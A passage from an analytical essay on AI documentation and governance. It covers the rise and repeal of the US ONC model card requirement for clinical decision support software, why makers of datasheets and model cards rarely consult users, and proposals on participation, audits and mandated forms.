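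However, ONC let each organisation decide who could see the attributes, where in the software and when, and urged clinicians to make sure they were included. It recommended reading the attributes to spot tools that might discriminate, since discriminatory outcomes could violate civil rights law, but it did not require anyone to do so.

A low opening rate may mean that clinicians looked for the card but could not access it, had never heard of it, or knew where it was but were too busy to open it. A shorter card might help the busy clinicians but would not help the others.

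HIMSS notes that the rule required certified software to let a "limited end-user pool" write or revise the source attributes, which sounds more like a job for a hospital's technical or governance staff than for every nurse. Patients generally have a legal right to see the information behind recommendations about their care, and ONC wrote that this could include a predictive tool's source attributes. That right comes from a different law, so the repeal does not end it, but a hospital that never received the attributes cannot share them.

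Some evidence suggests that hospitals used the attributes when choosing tools. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of a guide for academic medical centres, lists them as a required item on its checklist for new clinical AI. It also reports that the rule led several major centres to adopt the model card format in their governance programmes. The checklist is only a recommendation, so it cannot show how many committees asked for the attributes or rejected a tool after reading them.

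### From proposal to repeal

ONC proposed the repeal in December 2025, before the requirement was a year old. *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, ONC's summary of the proposal, says the agency wanted to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria and revise seven. One of the revisions would "fully remove" the model card requirements. The law firm Reed Smith reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

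Another law firm, Nelson Mullins (2025), called the requirements narrow but counted them among the only federal transparency safeguards for healthcare AI. In a February 2026 letter about the proposal, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to a nutrition label.

ONC released the final rule, HTI-5, on 26 October 2026. It removed 14 certification criteria instead of the proposed 34 and revised seven, according to Vaidya (2026), *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. The final rule still drops the model card requirement. Developers will no longer have to display the source attributes, keep them up to date, or manage the risks of predictive tools under federal certification, according to Pennic (2026), *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department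 of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. By then developers will have had to provide the cards for just under two years.

### How strong the agency's reasons are

Nonalgorithmic reports three reasons for the repeal: clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, the compliance burden discouraged investment, and algorithm safety is already the job of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and a federal rule against discrimination. Gayed (2026), in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, an investment newsletter that favours the repeal, adds that ONC had not seen benefits that justified the cost and thought the requirement affected relatively few developers.

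The claim about clinicians is plausible, since hospital staff work under pressure and a card with 31 fields takes time to read. But neither Nonalgorithmic nor Gayed reports how often anyone opened a card or how many clinicians had access. The observation also comes from the requirement's first two years, when some hospitals may still have been deciding whom to give access. A single observation of low use from that period cannot show whether use was rising, falling or flat.

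ONC had much more detailed evidence about another function it proposed to drop from certification, a tool that helps clinicians merge a patient's medication, allergy and problem lists from different providers. Its Federal Register proposal cites 2024 usage reports from three large developers. One of them, Epic, reported that its customers had reconciled 66 million medications. ONC argued that developers would keep such a widely used function without a federal requirement. With the model cards, it treated low use as a reason for repeal. These arguments are compatible, but together they suggest that ONC might have proposed dropping the model card requirement even if users had opened the cards often.

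The small number of affected developers is a weak argument because, according to the same proposal, Epic, Oracle and Meditech together provide most of the health record systems used in the United States. A requirement that affected only these three could still produce cards for most of the country's hospitals.

Relying on other regulators also leaves a gap because, as Nonalgorithmic points out, many decision support tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. The rule against discrimination is the only federal safeguard left for these tools. In 2024, ONC recommended using the source attributes to help comply with that rule, because they show whether a tool uses race or disability as an input. Hospitals will still have to avoid discriminatory tools, but developers will no longer have to give them this information.

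### Bedside readers and committee readers

A large majority of the public comments on the model cards opposed removing them, according to Nonalgorithmic, and some argued that the cards' real readers are a hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams. These teams could ask for the card before a tool went live and later compare the developer's promises with the tool's performance. ONC acknowledged that transparency has value but went ahead with the repeal.

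ONC and these commenters could both be right about the facts. Suppose a hospital has 2,000 clinicians and a six-person committee that approves AI tools. The committee reads every field of the card for a sepsis alert and has the alert switched off in the children's wards, where nobody had tested it. No clinician opens the card. The share of people using it would be zero among clinicians and 0.3 percent among all 2,006 people, yet the card changed the care of every child on those wards. In the earlier break-even calculation, a committee member's reading could be worth far more than a clinician's.

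Low use at the bedside is therefore a better argument against the bedside screen than against the record. ONC could in principle have dropped the screen and still required developers to give each customer the same facts in a document. Developers would not have had to build a display for clinicians, but they would still have had to collect the facts and keep them current, which may cost more.

The commenters' case also has a weakness, because they named the readers without showing how many there were. A procurement team that could have asked for a card may never have done so, or may have filed it unread. Researchers could check by asking a sample of hospitals for their AI committees' minutes and counting how often a source attribute led a committee to reject, restrict or question a tool. A log of who opened each card would be easier to collect, but it would miss committee members who read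 a printed copy at a meeting.

ONC did change another part of the proposal in response to comments. It had planned to remove all 13 privacy and security criteria, but kept them after most commenters on the subject objected, Gayed reports. Healthcare providers had warned that they would have to check for the security features themselves. Small and rural providers were especially worried, because they have little power to negotiate such features into contracts.

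Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to make the model card's 31 attributes a condition of purchase and to request them again with every model update. A large teaching hospital with its own lawyers and data scientists may be able to insist on this, but a rural hospital with 25 beds probably has to accept the developer's standard contract. Gayed sees in ONC's choices the principle that security should stay under federal rules because buyers can't easily verify it, while the market can decide how developers explain their AI. But hospitals also can't easily verify what data a model learned from unless the developer tells them.

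### What developers said, and what the cards cost

On the day the final rule was released, the EHR Association (2026), which represents developers of health record software, said it was still evaluating the rule but was pleased that ONC had adopted a number of the association's recommendations. The statement did not mention the model cards, so it doesn't show how burdensome developers found them.

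Before proposing the repeal, ONC reviewed responses to several government requests for ideas on deregulation. Some respondents found the certification requirements too rigid and costly, and a poor fit for specialised technologies such as AI. One wanted to avoid undue demands on developers, especially those of "limited direct benefit" to healthcare providers or patients. The Federal Register summary does not connect any of these remarks to model cards specifically.

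Model cards required considerable work. Gayed explains that for each predictive tool, a developer had to build a screen showing how the model was trained and validated, and then keep the information current. If the tool changed, the developer might have to test it and revise the card again. Developers could avoid this work by not supplying predictive tools, since certification did not require them. This gives some support to the claim that the rule discouraged investment, but establishing it would require evidence of tools that developers abandoned or delayed because of the cards.

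The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes ONC, estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion. Pennic describes this as the present value of saving $108.1 million a year indefinitely from 2027. The estimate covers the whole rule, which removes 14 criteria and revises seven, and the model cards were part of only one of the revised criteria. The cost of the cards can't be worked out from this total, even by dividing it equally among the 21 changes, because some criteria take much more work to meet than others.

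The repeal could also create new work for developers. Under HTI-1, they could prepare one set of answers for all customers. If hospitals now write their own requirements, a developer may have to answer a differently worded questionnaire from each one about the same sepsis alert. This could take more or less work than the federal cards did, depending on how many hospitals ask.

### Consultation before and after the rule

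ONC consulted people through public comment on HTI-1 before imposing the requirement, but kept the decision for itself. The American Health Information Management Association (AHIMA), whose members manage patient records, took part. AHIMA (2024) lists the decision support criterion among the HTI-1 provisions the association had supported. Record managers are plausible readers of a model card, but their support for the requirement is not evidence that a doctor would open one during a shift.

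Public comment was also poorly suited to finding this out, because commenters could object to the proposed list of facts but could not try screens that developers had yet to build. ONC chose the facts, each developer designed its own display, and each hospital decided who could see it. A hospital could have supported all 31 attributes in 2023 and then found in 2025 that the attributes were five clicks away from the alert they described.

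ONC published its guide a month before the requirement began. In it, ONC tells clinicians to ask their developers when and how the new functions will be available, but does not mention any trial of the display with clinicians or hospital committees. A small trial would have been simple. Researchers could have given ten doctors and ten members of AI committees a completed card for a sepsis alert, asked them to decide whether to treat a patient or buy the tool, for example, and watched which fields they used. If the doctors had ignored the card and the committee members had relied on it, ONC would have known before 2025 that it was writing for the wrong reader, or at least that it needed two versions, like the two tiers of the British transparency standard.

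Such a trial might not have prevented the repeal. A new administration had ordered agencies to cut regulations, and ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), presents its changes as part of that programme. Better evidence of use would have given the cards' supporters a stronger reply to ONC, but the order to deregulate would still have stood. The timing also makes it hard to tell whether a badly designed form or a change of policy caused the repeal, because either would have led to it at about the same time.

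Hospitals' behaviour after 28 December 2026 will provide some evidence about who read the cards. If governance and procurement teams relied on them, many of those teams should start demanding the same facts in their contracts. Researchers would need to look at large and small hospitals separately, since a rural hospital that stops receiving the cards may have wanted them but lacked the bargaining power to insist.

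## Why makers seldom consult users, and whether it would help

Users can be hard for tool makers to reach. Most makers of dataset documentation tools are academics, while the engineers who fill in forms for commercial systems work for companies with launch deadlines and confidential information. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues argue that the fast pace of industry can prevent companies from explaining their circumstances to outside researchers. The researchers then rely on theories from other disciplines and release a first version, expecting someone else to use or extend it. This separation probably doesn't fully explain why makers seldom consult users, though, because nearly half of the publications Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues reviewed were written with people in industry.

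In *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023) met several obstacles when they sought practitioners' help designing a report format and two procedures for involving users in audits of AI products. Twenty-five people completed the screening form, 18 qualified and 12 took part, for $35 an hour. The researchers planned to interview each person and hold a design session later. But one of the first five participants was too busy to come back, so they combined the two sessions for everyone else. This kept people in the study but left the researchers no time to think about what each person had said before designing with them.

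Concerns about confidentiality probably also discouraged people from taking part. Practitioners are often wary of such studies because they might have to admit to faults that their company hasn't disclosed, or criticise its culture. Some makers of dataset tools collected comments online so that practitioners didn't have to identify themselves. Anonymity protects the people who comment but makes it harder to show whose request changed the form.

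Academic rewards may also discourage makers from consulting users. Makers can publish a new template as soon as they have tried it on an example, but they may spend months negotiating access to a company and have nothing to publish. The small number of evaluated tools fits this explanation, but a lack of money or contacts would produce the same pattern, and the reviewers did not ask makers about their motives.

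Makers would also have to pay people for their time. In their 2026 review of 161 studies of industry practice, Deng and colleagues describe teams that wanted outside experts to help evaluate a model but had neither the budget nor a schedule that suited the experts. The payments can be modest. Paying 20 job applicants $35 an hour to attend two two-hour sessions about a model card would cost $2,800. Finding the applicants and running the sessions would cost more, and someone would have to budget for all of this before the project began.

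### What companies use participation for

Companies do consult people about AI, but mostly for commercial reasons. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) compared the goals of participation described in official guidance with what companies do. They analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including governments, international bodies and civil society groups but not companies. They then surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten of them.

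The guidance gives five main reasons for involving people. The last column of the table contains the researchers' own estimates, based on the survey and interviews.

| What guidance wants from participation | Organisations, out of 29 | How much current practice contributes |
|---|---|---|
| A shift in who makes decisions | 26 | Very little |
| A better understanding of where and how people will use the system | 26 | A moderate amount, for a narrow group |
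| Earlier warning of risks | 22 | A moderate amount, for a narrow group |
| Public understanding and trust | 16 | Very little |
| Public scrutiny and monitoring | 15 | Little, for a narrow group |

In the survey, 58 percent of practitioners said they involved people to understand their needs, 48 percent to make the system easier to use and 41 percent to meet customers' expectations. Only 11 percent wanted to give affected people a say. Legal requirements were a reason for 28 percent, who ranked them second on average.

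Practitioners chose participants in line with these motives. Typical end users took part in 58 percent of projects. Thirty-two percent of practitioners said their system affected people who did not use it, but only 11 percent involved such people. Twenty-eight percent said their system affected the general public, and 4 percent involved members of the public. Practitioners were not significantly more likely to involve a group they expected their system to affect, but 4 percent of 130 is only about five people, so the survey could have missed a real difference.

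Consultation also tended to come late. The most common methods were prototype and usability testing, when the system's purpose was already settled. None of the ten interviewees had set a system's objectives with users or affected people. Eight said that what they learned from stakeholders could conflict with commercial interests, and seven said it could conflict with the beliefs of managers or colleagues. One described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". Nearly half said it was hard to get colleagues to act on the findings.

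Kallina and colleagues recruited 99 of the 130 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They could not filter directly for AI practitioners, so they relied on screening questions. The sample was mostly male and based in the UK. The invitation mentioned stakeholder involvement, which probably attracted people who already cared about it, so involvement in ordinary practice may be narrower still. The survey asked about AI systems, not the forms that describe them, but a firm that never asks applicants about its hiring model is unlikely to ask them about the model card.

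### Affected people who are hard to reach

A company knows who its customers are, but it often has no list of the people whose words or pictures are in its training data. For *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers about their place in AI development. They define secondary stakeholders as people who influence AI systems but have no direct contract with one. In their account, meaningful participation requires people to be informed, then to consent, and finally to be able to affect the outcome.

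One volunteer moderator knew that companies used her online community's content to train language models. She had never agreed to this, and her only choices were to accept this use or leave the community. Many of her fellow moderators did not think about it. A tool maker could ask this moderator what a datasheet should record about consent, but would have to explain to her colleagues how the issue affected them before asking them the same question.

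Practitioners who wanted to do better struggled with scale. One researcher wrote articles to inform the public about language models, but this felt "hollow" because she could not tell whether they reached the people whose data she used. She also saw no way to ask each person for consent unless online platforms built one. A developer of public sector tools wanted longer projects and more resources because it took many conversations to understand the people a system would affect.

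Ajmani and colleagues recruited through researchers' groups, advocacy mailing lists and moderators' forums, so their participants probably knew more about AI than most people whose data is in a training set. The study had only 12 participants, so it can identify problems but not show how common they are. To consult very large groups, a tool maker will usually have to go through representatives, such as a moderators' association or a jobseekers' organisation, which may have interests of their own.

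### Would consultation make people use the tools?

Engineers, validators and applicants each know things that tool makers cannot easily guess. A form designed without them may require records that nobody kept, or give the right facts to the wrong reader, as may have happened with the model cards for US hospital software. In more than 100 of the 161 papers in the 2026 review by Deng and colleagues, researchers describe tools and guidelines as too abstract for real development work, a problem that practitioners could help to fix.

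Poor design may not be the main reason people neglect these tools. More than 120 of the papers mention that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development, and a better design will not help an engineer who has no time to complete a datasheet.

Changes in use over time also suggest that incentives and management support matter. Before 2022, few practitioners in the studies knew fairness toolkits such as Fairlearn. Since 2023, researchers have found many practitioners using and adapting them, and reported wider use of model cards and datasheets. In the same period, companies introduced formal policies and specialist jobs, and some practitioners' performance targets began to include good documentation. The original model card and datasheet date from 2018, so a recent redesign with users is unlikely to explain their wider use. This comparison is only suggestive,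 because the earlier and later studies mostly involved different people.

Legal duties also have visible effects. Privacy ranked first in all four surveys in the review that compared practitioners' concerns, and Deng and colleagues attribute this to existing privacy law. British departments published many more transparency records once the government required them. However, a duty can produce a completed form without much actual work. In finance, human resources and healthcare, companies often made fairness testing a formal requirement without assigning anyone with the expertise to do it.

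Workflow fit, or how well a tool suits people's existing routines, is only partly a rival explanation, because talking to engineers is a good way to learn that they want a form inside the software they already use. Management support is a clearer rival, because redesigning a form cannot make an executive read an engineer's answers.

### How to separate the causes

An experiment could test two causes at once. A large company would randomly assign its teams one of two datasheet templates covering the same topics, one drafted by researchers alone and the other co-designed with engineers and validators. Half the teams in each group would also get credit for documentation in their performance reviews. Someone would then check the answers against the company's records. The table gives invented figures for the share of datasheets that are complete and accurate.

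| Datasheet | No credit for the work | Credit for the work |
|---|---|---|
| Drafted by researchers alone | 20% | 60% |
| Co-designed | 30% | 85% |

Here, co-design adds 10 percentage points without credit and 25 with it, while credit adds 40 points to the ordinary form and 55 to the co-designed one. Incentives would be the larger cause, but consulting users would still be worthwhile, especially once people had a reason to do the work. If the co-designed form had reached 75 percent without credit, poor design would have been the bigger obstacle.

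The other causes need different comparisons. To test workflow fit, the company could put the same questions in a separate document for some teams and in the release software for others. To test management support, it could require an executive to discuss the answers with only some teams before launch. To test a legal duty, a government could introduce it in stages and compare departments that must comply now with similar ones that have another year. Each trial should also record whether readers acted on the answers.

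### Objections to participation

Even if consultation improves a tool, it can be unfair to the people consulted. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane et al., 2020) warns of "participation-washing", in which organisations describe work as participatory although it exploits people or gives them little influence. It distinguishes participation as work, as consultation and as justice. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) gives examples of each. People do unpaid work when a company trains a model on their data without consent. They are consulted when they attend a one-off focus group. Participation as justice means a lasting relationship in which communities help decide whether to build the model at all.

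A job applicant could unknowingly do the first kind of participation if the firm trained its model on her interview. If the firm later invited her to discuss the model card for an hour, it could advertise the card as "designed with applicants" even if it ignored everything she said. *Power to the People?* (2022) lists model cards and datasheets among recent participatory tools, so a company might even present publishing a card as a form of participation.

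Sloane and colleagues want organisations to recognise participation as work, adapt consultation to its setting and make long-term commitments when they promise justice. They also propose a database of failed participation projects so others can learn from them. Paying users addresses part of the objection. All 12 practitioners in the 2023 study by Deng and colleagues said they paid the users who tested their products, but payment gave those users no control over what happened next. A tool maker can answer the charge of publicity-seeking by publishing what people asked for, what changed and which requests it refused.

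Participants may also be unrepresentative. Six of the 12 practitioners relied heavily on personal networks or existing relationships with users. One American company with few Asian employees struggled to find people from Japan and Korea to check how its product labelled a sea between the two countries. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the consultation. An atypical engineer can still show the tool maker that a question can't be answered because the records don't exist, but a group of engineers cannot decide on behalf of applicants which questions to cut.

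Consultation can also amplify people who already have influence. Eight of the 12 practitioners said their companies would put some users' problems ahead of others'. One expected the business team to favour researchers from a major institute over a single user from a community college, and called this "yelling power". Campaigners made a similar complaint about the drafting of the European form for general-purpose models. It can also be hard to get research with small groups approved. One practitioner's colleagues wanted large-scale evidence before approving research with a new community, but none existed because nobody had studied it. Reserving places and money for weaker groups would help.

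Delay is a more practical objection. If a tool maker spends a year on workshops, engineers go without the form for that year, and people may be harmed by faults it would have revealed. Publishing a provisional version avoids some of this delay, as long as the maker sets a date for revising it. Consultation can also be quick when its scope is narrow. A few engineers with real datasets can find the form's unanswerable questions in an afternoon, but deciding what applicants are entitled to know will take longer.

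### Who should choose an auditor's questions

Companies that help design the tools used to check them have a conflict of interest. The conflict matters less for a datasheet that one engineer writes for another, because both want accurate information. It matters more in an audit, where the company may benefit if the auditor finds nothing.

The 2023 study by Deng and colleagues included two contrasting designs for user audits. In one, developers chose which parts of a system users could audit, who was eligible and how they would do it. In the other, users made these choices and the company saw only the results. One practitioner pointed out that developers leading an audit look for mistakes in a product, while users might believe the product "shouldn't even exist". Six of the 12 practitioners worried about bad publicity, especially from audits led by users. Another practitioner said a report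 in the proposed format "would be extremely useful if it only goes to us".

Companies' fear of publicity is understandable. One team had invited users to look for problems, and the users posted the worst result on social media instead of reporting it. But a company that designs an audit tool to prevent this could remove the public's main means of putting pressure on it. Deng and colleagues suggest borrowing from security research, where people who find a flaw give the company a fixed time to repair it before they publish.

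Suppose an auditor asks a firm that uses a model to screen job applicants, "What share of applicants over 50 does the model reject?" The firm says it does not record age and proposes a different question, "Has the firm tested for age bias?" The first point is useful because it tells the auditor to get the data elsewhere, perhaps from applicants who volunteer their age. The new question is much weaker, since the firm could truthfully answer "yes" even if the model failed the test. Audit tool makers should therefore ask companies what records they hold and how to read them, but let auditors, regulators and affected people choose the questions.

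Paying for an audit can give a company similar influence. In their 2026 review, Deng and colleagues argue that evaluators whom a company funds or commissions are not truly independent, because the company decides what they assess and on what terms. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft, so they were criticising an arrangement that could benefit their own employer. Deng and colleagues also cite legal research which found that American courts accepted employers' anti-discrimination procedures as evidence of diligence, even where little else had changed. A weak audit form could protect a company in the same way.

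### Three proposals

Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues want researchers in human-computer interaction to pause work on new documentation tools and study the institutions that are supposed to use them. They suggest examining how professional bodies have agreed on standards, what evidence of usefulness companies would accept, and how employees can raise ethical problems together. An employee who objects alone may lose her job or be moved to other work.

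A pause on new general-purpose dataset templates makes sense, because dozens already exist and another untested one would probably add little. The case for a pause is weaker for audit tools, because auditors still lack ways to get data and communicate their findings. A pause among academics also wouldn't stop companies and governments from issuing forms, and those forms might then get less outside criticism. Researchers could adopt a narrower version of the proposal and test an existing template before publishing a new one.

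The second proposal is to build narrower tools with the people who will use them. In the 2026 review by Deng and colleagues, 19 of the 161 papers propose tools for a particular application, field or stage of development, and practitioners helped to design many of them. A datasheet for job interviews could include questions about accents, the job advertised and who judged the answers, and leave out questions that only make sense for medical images. Its makers would also know whom to invite to help design it. So far, studies of co-designed tools have reported better drafts and favourable ratings more often than changed decisions.

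If each documentation tool covers only one field, an employer that buys a hiring model and a payroll model might receive two unrelated documents, and a small supplier might have to complete a different form for each industry. A short common section followed by questions for each field would reduce the problem, but someone would have to maintain both parts. Narrower tools are most promising where producers already have a reason to fill them in.

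The third proposal is to mandate a form first and revise it based on how it is used. A legal duty gives managers a reason to pay for the work, and companies often start preparing before it takes effect. It also produces enough completed forms to show which questions people leave blank. Deng and colleagues recommend rules with parts that regulators can update, and cite the EU AI Act's annexes as an example. They also want companies to show what they did about the risks they identified, since a company that only has to report risks can comply without changing anything.

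A bad first version could become permanent, or a government could withdraw the duty before anyone improves the form, as happened with the American rule on clinical software. A regulator could reduce both risks by running a small trial before the duty begins and setting a date for revision. It would also need to collect evidence about readers from the start.

A mandate could require consultation as well as documentation. Kallina and colleagues suggest a compulsory impact assessment at the start of a project, in which the company reports how it agreed on the system's purpose with affected communities. The hiring firm would then have to talk to applicants before it built the model. It could still hold one meeting, record that it had consulted them and continue as planned, unless the regulator also asked what the applicants had wanted and why the firm had refused.
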